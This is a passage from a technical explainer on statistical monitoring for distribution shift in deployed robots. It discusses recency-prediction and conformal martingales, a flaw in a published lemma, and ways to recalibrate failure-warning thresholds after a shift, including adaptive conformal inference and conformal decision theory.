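e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

A correct guess therefore multiplies it by 2e/(1 + e), or 1.46, and a wrong guess by 2/(1 + e), or 0.54. The two factors average exactly 1.

This is why the alarm level of 100 limits false alarms to 1%. Suppose 1,000 robots are in service, nothing shifts, and each robot's total stops changing once it reaches 100. The totals still average 1, so they add up to about 1,000, and at most about 10 can have reached 100. This holds for any number of episodes, so the 1% limit applies to the whole deployment, not to each check.

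Even if every guess is right, the total reaches only 95 after 12 episodes and passes 100 at the 13th. With some wrong guesses, an alarm after n episodes requires at least 0.62n + 4.6 right ones. The network's accuracy therefore has to exceed about 62% for the total to grow steadily:

| Share of right guesses | Typical factor per episode | Episodes to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.46 | 13 |
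| 90% | 1.32 | 17 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 26 |
| 70% | 1.08 | 58 |
| 65% | 1.03 | 154 |
| 60% | 0.98 | the total shrinks |

The result in the last row comes from the choice of factors. The monitor in effect bets 46% of its total on each guess, which is too much for a network that is right only 60% of the time. With a bet of 20%, the factors would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the total would reach 100 after about 229 episodes. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) describes a similar test that adjusts the size of its bets to the quality of the classifier. This adjustment would be an easy improvement to recency prediction.

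No choice of bets guarantees that a shift will be detected. Luo, Sinha and colleagues point out that a shift can be too small for any test to find, and that an adversary could always design one that a given monitor would miss.

### A gap in the proof

The 1% limit can fail even if each guess is right half of the time. Luo, Sinha and colleagues claim in Lemma 2 that the total is a martingale if the guesses are exchangeable and each is right with the same known probability. As printed, the lemma is false. Suppose a single coin flip determined whether all the guesses were right or all were wrong. The guesses would be exchangeable, and each would be right with probability one half, but the total would pass 100 at the 13th episode in half of all deployments.

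The proof relies on de Finetti's theorem, under which an infinite series of exchangeable guesses behaves like flips of one coin with an unknown bias Z. It then averages over all possible values of Z without taking the earlier guesses into account. But after 12 right guesses in a row, the coin is probably biased towards right guesses, so the total will grow on average at the next step.

The total is a martingale if each guess is a fair coin *given everything that came before*. Using each held-back episode only once secures this:

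1. Take as given all the episodes that the monitor has processed so far, including the earlier pairs, and the network that it has trained on them.
2. The next pair consists of a new episode and a held-back one that the monitor has never used. By exchangeability, each of the two is equally likely to be the new one, and nothing in step 1 depends on which it is.
3. The network's choice depends only on the two episodes and on the past, so it is right with probability one half, whatever happened before.

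Reusing held-back episodes breaks step 2. In an extreme case, an engineer pairs one held-back image with every new one, and the network always guesses that the darker image is newer. The first 13 guesses are all right if the held-back image is the brightest of the 14, which has probability 1/14, or 7%. Thirteen right guesses in a row would have probability 1 in 8,192 if each were a fair coin flip.

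It is unclear whether the experiments met the condition. Luo, Sinha and colleagues say they selected held-back episodes at random, but not whether they could select the same one twice. In the test with nightfall, they had 213 held-back images and the alarms came after about 14 episodes, so they could have avoided reusing any image. In the tests without a shift, they had 200 past episodes and 200 new ones. If they held back a third of the past episodes, about 67, every run without an alarm must have reused some.

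The damage was probably small, because 67 images vary much less as a group than a single image does. If the network always takes the darker image to be newer and the monitor draws held-back images with replacement, a rough calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% instead of just under 1%. The measured rate was 2 in 300, which at 95% confidence is compatible with any true rate up to 2.1%.

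An engineer who is short of past episodes can also reuse them and correct the odds. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, consider a monitor that ranks each new score among the same n old ones. The n old scores leave n + 1 gaps in which a new score can fall. If nothing has shifted, the t-th new score falls in a given gap with probability

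(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

With one old image, this gives a chance of 1/2 that the first new image is darker, then 2/3 for the second if the first was darker, then 3/4, and so on. A monitor that bets against these odds stays within its false-alarm limit however often it reuses the old data. But if a shift is present from the start, later scores carry less evidence of it. With n old scores, the average signal in the t-th new score is proportional to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it has halved by the time there are as many new scores as old ones. The method also needs a score fixed in advance, so it can't use a network that keeps learning.

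### Betting on ranks instead of guesses

Vovk (2019) wrote in *Testing randomness* that all known methods of testing for a shift online were based on conformal martingales. These usually work with p-values, and Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when a model needs retraining. The monitor scores how strange each new episode looks, for instance by its distance to the most similar earlier episode. The episode's p-value is the share of all episodes so far, including itself, that are at least as strange. If the episodes are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

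The monitor bets against this. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the total by

1 + c(p − 0.5)

where c is −1, 0 or 1. With c at −1, a very strange episode multiplies the total by almost 1.5, so an alarm at 100 takes at least 12 episodes. The speed limit is thus almost the same as for recency prediction. In practice the difference lies in the score. A conformal martingale detects only changes that affect a score somebody chose beforehand, while the recency network learns what distinguishes new episodes from old ones.

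A conformal martingale adds each new episode to the pool it uses to rank later ones. After 100 ordinary episodes and 100 shifted ones, half of the pool comes from the new conditions, so another shifted episode no longer looks strange. Recency prediction avoids this problem because the held-back episodes all date from before deployment.

Conformal martingales depend on the p-values being independent, just as recency prediction depends on fair guesses. Prinster and colleagues corrected a similar mistake in their theorem. In the first four versions of their paper, they claimed the p-values were independent under conditions that were too weak. The fifth version includes a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value has the right distribution but the third depends on the second. They added the missing condition, which holds in the setting they tested.

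According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the false-alarm guarantee of a conformal martingale holds only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone. An engineer can easily violate this condition in practice by looking at the raw data before deciding. With recency prediction and single-use episodes, the engineer can inspect every episode the monitor has already processed without losing the guarantee, because the proof conditions on all of them.

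### The taxiing tests

Luo, Sinha and colleagues tested recency prediction on an aircraft in a flight simulator, which taxied along the centreline of a runway. The past data came from 639 runs in the morning and afternoon. The monitors then received images from 361 evening runs in order, starting at 5 pm, and had to detect the fading light. The researchers compared recency prediction with two conformal martingales, one based on distances between raw images and one on distances between features from a pretrained network. All three had an alarm level of 100:

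| | Recency prediction | Conformal, raw images | Conformal, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of episodes before the alarm | 14.5 | 161 | 37 |
| Runs of the test without an alarm, out of 100 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Average time of the alarm | 5:12 pm | 7:25 pm | 5:30 pm |
| False alarms in 300 tests without a shift | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In separate simulations, an aircraft steered by a vision network trained only on morning images consistently failed to taxi after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised its alarm 68 minutes, or about 80 taxi runs, earlier.

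An average of 14.5 episodes is close to the minimum of 13, and means that the network guessed right about 95% of the time from the start. This is surprising, because the first evening images look much like those from the afternoon. Probably the network had already learned to tell mornings from afternoons, and the evening continued the same trend. In another test, somebody had knocked the camera slightly askew, and nothing in the past data resembled this. Recency prediction again detected the shift in all 100 trials, but took 21.8 episodes on average.

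Recency prediction detected the shift fastest for 13 of 15 kinds of artificial damage in one collection of small photographs and for 9 of 15 in another. For compression artefacts, which are hard to see in such small images, it needed more than 310 images in both collections, while the conformal martingale with learned features needed 117 and 36.

### One docking robot

The hardware test used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft docking at a space station. The robot navigates by looking at a printed target. After 30 dockings with a clean target, Luo, Sinha and colleagues added one white strip to the target after each docking to imitate chipping paint. Recency prediction raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

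This was a single sequence, so it shows that an early alarm is possible but not how often to expect one. The failure came late partly because the damage grew one strip at a time. If the target had lost most of its paint at once, the robot might have failed at the next docking, and a monitor with these factors needs at least 13 episodes to raise an alarm. Luo, Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend the method for gradual shifts. A large fleet can also catch sudden ones, provided they don't make the robots fail immediately, because 13 robots that each complete one run supply 13 episodes at once.

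### Shifts that begin late

In the taxiing and docking tests with a shift, the shift began at or just after the first new episode. A real robot may work normally for months first, and the total shrinks meanwhile. When the network guesses right half the time, the total's logarithm falls by 0.12 per episode on average, so after 100 ordinary episodes a typical total is about six millionths. If a shift then begins and the network guesses right 80% of the time, the alarm takes about 92 episodes instead of 26. After 1,000 ordinary episodes, it takes nearly 700.

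The monitor can address this by keeping some of its stake in reserve. It divides its initial total of 1 into shares and waits until episode s to start betting with share s. If share s is 1/(s(s + 1)), the shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm limit stays at 1%. If a shift occurs after 1,000 ordinary episodes, the share that starts at episode 1,001 is about a millionth. It has to grow by a factor of 100 million to trigger an alarm, which takes about 102 episodes at 80% accuracy.

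*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses this idea with a more efficient division and bets that adapt automatically. Its monitor compares new scores, each a single number, with a fixed set of old scores and allows for the error in that set. In the paper's tests, the delay of an earlier monitor of the same type grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary observations. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations, the new monitor detected it two to five times faster than the older methods. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a method limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

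An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can avoid this by using the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also apply to conformal martingales. The procedure adds up the evidence since every possible starting point. It guarantees only that the *average* time until a false alarm is long, so a false alarm will come eventually.

### Changes that the inputs don't show

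A monitor that uses only camera images can't detect the invisible ice under the car. The recency network does no better than chance, so the total shrinks however many failures the warning system misses.

A monitor can detect such a change from transitions, each made up of a state, the action taken and the next state. A car braking fully from 10 metres per second slows to about 3 within a second on dry asphalt, but only to about 9 on ice. A network given the speed before, the braking command and the speed after could easily tell the two surfaces apart. Luo, Sinha and colleagues note that their method accepts system dynamics as input, but they tested it only on images and one set of wine measurements.

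The engineer can also give the monitor the prediction model's errors, here 6 metres per second. A random moment from each drive would rarely include hard braking, so it is better to record each drive's largest error. Detectors calibrated on successful runs similarly record the largest score from each run.

Transitions can also change because the robot visits other places. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) separates the two causes in a different setting, using one conformal martingale that compares each input with all the others and a second that also considers the labels, and so detects a changed relation between inputs and labels. For a robot, the second martingale would compare the outcome of an action only with outcomes of similar actions in similar states.

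Running several monitors at once can help locate the cause of a shift. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran one recency monitor on the simulated aircraft's inputs and another on its outputs. They expected camera noise to change only the inputs and a new airport to change both. The correct monitor raised an alarm after an average of 15 episodes for the noise and 22 for the new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for conformal martingales. On ice, a monitor on the robot's actions might detect that the controller brakes earlier and longer than before. But each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so two together have up to a 2% chance. Averaging their totals and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100 brings the limit back to 1%.

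Robots that learn a model of their surroundings, often called a world model, already compute predictions that a monitor can check. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares predicted states with actual ones and flags a change when the error exceeds a threshold. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) compares the error with its recent average using CUSUM, a classical test that accumulates deviations. That test responds only to abrupt changes, since a slow drift also moves the average. For a motor that wears out over months, recency prediction on the errors seems better suited, because its held-back episodes stay the same.

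### Harmless shifts

A recency monitor also raises an alarm if the airport repaints its runway markings, even when the aircraft taxis as well as before. Luo, Sinha and colleagues value early alarms because performance can collapse suddenly, as when a bolt loosens unnoticed until it falls out. But if most alarms come from harmless changes, engineers may stop investigating them.

Prinster and colleagues filter out some harmless shifts by reweighting. An ordinary conformal martingale runs on the inputs X. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to reweight old cases, as in calibration under covariate shift. The main monitor raises an alarm only if new cases still look strange after the reweighting. In a test with medical spending data, the mix of people changed in a way that made the prediction intervals more reliable. The ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while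 the weighted one adapted and raised none.

In principle, the weighted method can also detect changed dynamics. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the relation between the input X and the outcome Y has probably changed. An engineer could take X to be the state and action, and Y the next state. On ice, the same state and action lead to a different next state, while the distribution of X stays the same, at least until drivers adapt. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tabular and image data, not on robots.

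### Tracking the error directly

To ignore every harmless shift, an engineer can monitor the error itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance for how much the average loss may rise.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the old average loss from labelled data.
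3. After each new case, compute a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. The bound has to hold at all times at once, so that repeated checking doesn't add false alarms.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the two bounds each fail with probability at most 0.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. A version of the method allows the new data to keep drifting. It needs true outcomes, though they may arrive late or for only some cases.

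The obvious loss for a warning system is a failure without a warning, measured only over situations that end in failure. If the old miss rate is known to be exactly 5%, a monitor that bets optimally with an alarm level of 100 needs about 19 failures to detect a rise to 26%, and about 97 to detect a rise to 13%. If 1 situation in 50 ends in failure, that is about 950 and 4,850 situations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which larger rises in loss are detected sooner. The miss rate computed from a log will also be too high, because the log lacks the failures that warnings prevented.

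Prediction errors are easier to track than missed failures, because the engineer eventually learns the true gap between the cars on every drive. The engineer could count the situations in which the true gap was more than 2 metres smaller than the predicted one. This count rises on ice, where the model overestimates the gap, but not when better brakes make the model underestimate it. The count can also rise without affecting the miss rate, for example if the model starts to overestimate the gap only for cars that are far away.

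Ignoring harmless shifts makes detection slower. On three standard datasets, Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and compared conformal martingales with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracked how often prediction intervals missed the true value. With false alarms limited to 1% and a tolerance of zero, the conformal martingales took 115 to 192 cases on average to detect the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 475 to 813.

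## Resetting the threshold after deployment

A shift alarm signals that conditions have changed, but it doesn't measure how many failures the system now misses. The old threshold may still work, but the engineer can't guarantee that until they have recorded new failures and applied the direct rule to them.

In the meantime, warning all the time meets any target for missed warnings, but it shuts down a robot that stops at every warning. The operator can instead restrict what the robot does. On ice, driving at 5 metres per second instead of 10 cuts the stopping distance from 51 metres to 13, so the car no longer hits a stationary car 20 metres ahead. But failures at 5 metres per second calibrate the system only for that speed, so the engineer still needs failures at full speed before the car can return to it.

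Adding the new failures to the old ones can make the threshold too low. Suppose an engineer has 30 old failures and 10 new ones, and every new one scores higher than every old one. For a 5% target, the direct rule sets the threshold at the second-highest of the 40 scores. The system then misses 2 in 11 failures (18%) under the new conditions.

### How long recollection takes

Luo and colleagues call collecting failures again after a shift "not prohibitively costly", but the effort depends on how many runs it takes to record them. In their nuScenes tests, at least half of the calibration cases were probably failures, so recording 19 failures would take fewer than 40 scenes. At the Lyft failure rate of about 2%, it would take around 950.

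If 1 run in 1,000 fails, the 19,000 runs needed for 19 failures take 19 days for a fleet that completes 1,000 runs a day, but more than five years for a single robot that completes ten. By then the ice will have melted several times. The claim therefore holds for large fleets and for robots that fail often, but not for a single reliable robot. (A shift that makes failures ten times as common would also cut the number of runs by a factor of ten.)

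Stress tests can reduce the number of runs needed. If a test crew provokes a failure in every tenth run, it needs 190 runs, but the failures have to resemble those in service. Simulation costs even less, provided that the simulator models the new dynamics. A simulator that still models dry asphalt will stop the car 12.7 metres short of the obstacle and record a safe run. The failure that would occur on ice is then missing from the calibration set, so the threshold stays at about 11 metres. Simulating more runs doesn't correct the threshold, but it makes the engineer more confident in it.

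Using the same simulator for the predictions and the outcomes is even worse. If the simulator is deterministic, every predicted distance equals the true one, so the scores of all simulated failures are below the 2-metre limit, and the threshold is too.

The engineer can update the simulator without waiting for failures, because every hard braking manoeuvre shows how much grip the road has. The engineer can then check the new threshold against the first real failures. If it misses two of the first five, something is probably wrong, since this would happen only about 2% of the time if the true miss rate were 5%.

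### Failures that warnings prevent

These run counts are correct only if every failure appears in the log, but failures that drivers prevent by heeding warnings are never logged. If drivers heed every warning and the system misses 5% of failures, only 1 run in 20,000 ends in a failure. Recording 19 failures would take 380,000 runs, and all 19 would be ones the system missed.

Luo and colleagues leave to future work how much a warning system changes the outcomes it tries to predict.

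An engineer who recalibrates on the logged failures anyway will set the threshold too high. Suppose again that the scores of failures and safe situations follow bell curves four standard deviations apart, and that the system misses 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 situations that would end in failure, it warns in 950. Drivers heed a random share of these warnings, which always prevents the failure. The engineer then sets a new threshold that misses 5% of the failures in the log:

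| Warnings heeded | Failures in the log | Share of these without a warning | True miss rate after recalibration | False-alarm rate after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 525 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% | 0.25% | 12% |

The log contains every missed failure, and these have the highest scores, but it lacks many of the failures that the system caught. If drivers heed every warning, recalibrating a second time in the same way raises the false-alarm rate to 37%, and a third time to 64%. The miss rate stays below its target throughout, but with so many false alarms, drivers will probably stop heeding the warnings.

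The log also overstates the number of false alarms. In the earlier example with 200 failures in 10,000 situations, the system caught 190 failures and raised 98 false alarms. If drivers heed every warning, all 288 warnings look like false alarms, and the false-alarm rate appears to be 2.9% instead of 1%. If an engineer lowers the threshold in response, the system will miss more failures.

For detectors calibrated on successful runs, the error makes the system warn less often. Suppose the cup-placing robot's score reaches 5.2, an operator steps in, and the cup ends up on the shelf. If the engineer adds this run to the 20 successes, the threshold for a 5% limit rises from 3.6 to 5.2. Higher scores indicate more danger, so the detector will now miss more failures.

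### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is silent operation. In randomly chosen runs, the system records when it would have warned but doesn't issue the warning. The failures in these runs are valid calibration data, but they are real failures that happen without a warning. If the system is silent in 10% of runs, the share of failures without a warning rises from 5% to 14.5%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 19 silent failures takes about 190,000 runs. Allowing these failures may be acceptable if they are dropped boxes, but not if they are car crashes. Putting a test driver in the car reduces the danger, but the driver's braking hides whether the car would have crashed.

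Replay avoids real failures by restarting a simulator from the moment of the alarm and letting the run continue without an intervention, much as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted their simulated robot arms. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a calibration method that also requires knowing how each alternative decision would have turned out, and notes that this restricts where the method can be used. For the driver alert, the simulator needs the current dynamics and a guess about what the other driver would have done. The engineer can test the simulator on runs in which nobody intervened.

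A person can also judge the stopped runs, much as one labels the calibration runs in Feldman and colleagues' work. A reviewer could watch each recording up to the alarm, ideally without knowing there was an alarm, and decide whether they would have stopped the run.

Reviewers will probably overlook failures that look harmless, and these tend to have high predicted safety scores. If reviewers overlook the 5% of failures with the highest scores, a system calibrated to miss 5% of the rest will miss almost 10% of all failures. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies how to update a threshold when some of the reported outcomes are wrong.

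For most robots, human review seems the most practical of these options. Where failures are minor, operators can silence the warnings for a short time to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

### Updating the threshold after every failure

Instead of waiting for 19 new failures, the engineer can adjust the threshold after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple rule for this. The engineer keeps applying the direct rule, but replaces epsilon with a level that changes over time. For a warning system, the update after each failure is

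new level = old level + γ × (epsilon − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the system gave no warning and 0 if it did, and γ is a step size. If the target and starting level are both 5% and γ is 0.05, a missed failure lowers the level to 0.25%, which makes the system warn more readily. A caught failure raises it to 5.25%. The system always warns when the level is zero or below, and never warns when it is above 100%.

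Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the average miss rate that needs no assumption about how the failures arise:

1. When the level is below zero, the system catches every failure, so the level can only rise. Above 100%, it misses every failure, so the level can only fall. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. After T failures, the level has changed by γ × (epsilon × T − number of misses) in total.
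3. Since the total change is limited, the number of misses can't be far from epsilon × T. If a is the starting level,

| average miss rate − epsilon | ≤ ( max(a, 1 − a) + γ ) / (γT)

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.95 + 0.05)/(0.05T), or 20/T, so guaranteeing an average within 5 percentage points of the target takes 400 failures with known outcomes. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it takes 3,820.

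Most of those failures are needed only to rule out a system that is too cautious. An engineer who just wants to limit misses needs fewer. The level starts at 5% and can't fall below −5%, so the number of misses can exceed 5% of failures by at most 2. After 40 failures, the average miss rate is therefore at most 10%. With the smaller step size, guaranteeing the same limit takes 220 failures.

This is still a lot for a robot that rarely fails. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where every trading day supplies an outcome. They predicted daily volatility with a target error rate of 10%. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they showed four on which a fixed level clearly failed. It failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's error rate, averaged over two years at a time, varied no more than it would have if the errors had been independent.

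*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. A system that warned before 95 failures in a row and then missed five would satisfy it.

A large step size also makes the system swing between extremes. Suppose it starts with 19 recorded failures and misses the next one, which lowers the level to 0.25%. The direct rule then needs 399 recorded failures, so the system warns on every run. Even if the engineer adds each new failure to the calibration set, the constant warnings continue for another 12 failures, or about 12,000 runs at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. With a step size of 0.005, they continue for one more failure, but the level adapts more slowly to a real shift.

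Prevented failures cause a worse problem. If drivers heed every warning, only misses enter the log, and each one lowers the level by 4.75 points. After two misses, the level is below zero and the system always warns. Drivers then prevent every failure, so the log receives no new outcomes and the level stays below zero.

### Updating when only some outcomes are known

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the update to outcomes that are only sometimes known. When the engineer learns the outcome, the update uses γ/p instead of γ, where p is the probability of learning it. Otherwise the level stays the same. If p is 10%, each known outcome counts ten times, which makes up on average for the nine that are missing.

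The engineer has to know p, the probability that the outcome becomes known, and p must never be zero. Given the inputs, whether the outcome becomes known also can't depend on the outcome itself. Heeded warnings violate these conditions. If drivers heed every warning, p is zero for every failure that the system catches. If they heed only some, they probably respond to signs of danger that the system doesn't record, which would violate the second condition.

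Suppressing some warnings at random can restore the conditions. If the system suppresses a random tenth of its warnings and drivers heed all the others, p is 10% for failures it would have warned about and 100% for those it misses. A miss still lowers the level by 4.75 points, but a failure after a suppressed warning raises it by 2.5 points instead of 0.25. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, getting within 5 points of the target would take 580 failures, including the prevented ones.

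Zhao and colleagues state their bound for every sequence of outcomes, but their proof supports it only for the expected miss rate, averaged over which outcomes become known. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states the guarantee for the expected rate. If p is always 10%, there is a 1.5% chance that the engineer learns none of the first 40 outcomes. The level then stays the same even if the system misses all 40 failures, although the printed bound on the miss rate is 78%. The difference between the two guarantees disappears over very long runs.

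Zhao and colleagues calibrated a robot's uncertainty about what a human expert would do. The robot asks for help when its uncertainty is high, and the expert's action supplies the missing outcome. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cup to a goal, and the expert changed the goal in the fifth round. The expert's interventions rose from about 20% to 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for an older method that relies on disagreement between several networks. The expert's action fell outside the robot's predicted range up to 40% of the time at the change and about 20% later, compared with 100% and 40% for the older method.

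They also tested a real arm with seven joints that wiped a line off a whiteboard. When the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot asked for more help, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than robots trained with two of the older methods. These tests show that the update can respond to a change within a few runs. However, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are too short for a long-run guarantee to be very informative. Their robot also learned the right answer when it asked for help, whereas heeding a failure warning prevents anyone from learning whether the robot would have failed.

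*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of a heeded warning. In each round, the system either makes a prediction and gets no feedback on whether it was right, or makes no prediction and requests the true answer. Over T rounds, it makes these requests at random in about a T^(−1/3) fraction of them, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. The expected error rate exceeds the chosen level by at most an amount that also shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3).

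The engineer could make such queries by sending randomly chosen situations to a human reviewer. But the proof assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed in advance, and a warning that makes a driver brake changes the situations that follow. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, not robots.

### Calibrating the robot's decisions

Lekeufack and colleagues avoid the question of what would have happened without a warning. In Conformal Decision Theory, the engineer measures a loss from what the robot actually did, such as the share of grasps that failed, and updates a setting that controls how boldly the robot acts:

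new setting = old setting + η × (epsilon − loss)

Here η is the step size and ε is the highest acceptable average loss. A high loss makes the robot more cautious. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, so the robot can learn from every moment of operation instead of only from failures.

The method assumes that some setting is "eventually safe", meaning that if the robot stays at least that cautious for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most epsilon. After t steps, the average loss is then at most

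epsilon + ( (starting setting − safe setting)/η + K ) / t

A change in the dynamics can increase K. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 1.5 seconds to stop on dry asphalt but 10 seconds on ice. There may also be no safe setting.

All the tests were simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians recorded in a single video. With three of four step sizes, it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and hit a pedestrian. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions around the predicted paths took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at all three step sizes tested. Sometimes the regions left it no path, so it stopped, and pedestrians walked into it. This suggests that standing still isn't always a safe setting.

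The target in this test was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. A planner that ignored people altogether would also have met this target, because its average distance was 4.1 metres, yet it came within 16 centimetres of someone and counted as having collided. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on which loss it limits.

In another test, a simulated robot picked items off a conveyor belt and adjusted the belt's speed to keep failures to at most 5% of grasps. Over 1,000 simulations, the average failure rate stayed within that limit, and the robot did about as well as one that knew the right speed from the start. The relation between speed and failures never changed, so the simulations didn't test a shift in the dynamics. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the method to several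 robots at once, each of which learns only later whether its predictions were right.

For the driver alert, the engineer could count a loss of 1 for every drive with a failure and use the calibration level as the setting. Suppose the target is 1 failure in 1,000 drives, the level starts at 5% and η is 0.05. If constant warnings prevented every failure, there would be at most 12 failures in 10,000 drives. The engineer wouldn't need to know which warnings were justified. But this method doesn't bound the share of failures that occur without a warning, and constant warnings won't prevent every failure if drivers ignore them.

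The update also makes the system less cautious after every safe drive. After 19,000 drives without a failure, the level would reach 100%, and the system would soon stop warning until the next failure. An engineer should therefore choose a target only if that many failures would be acceptable.
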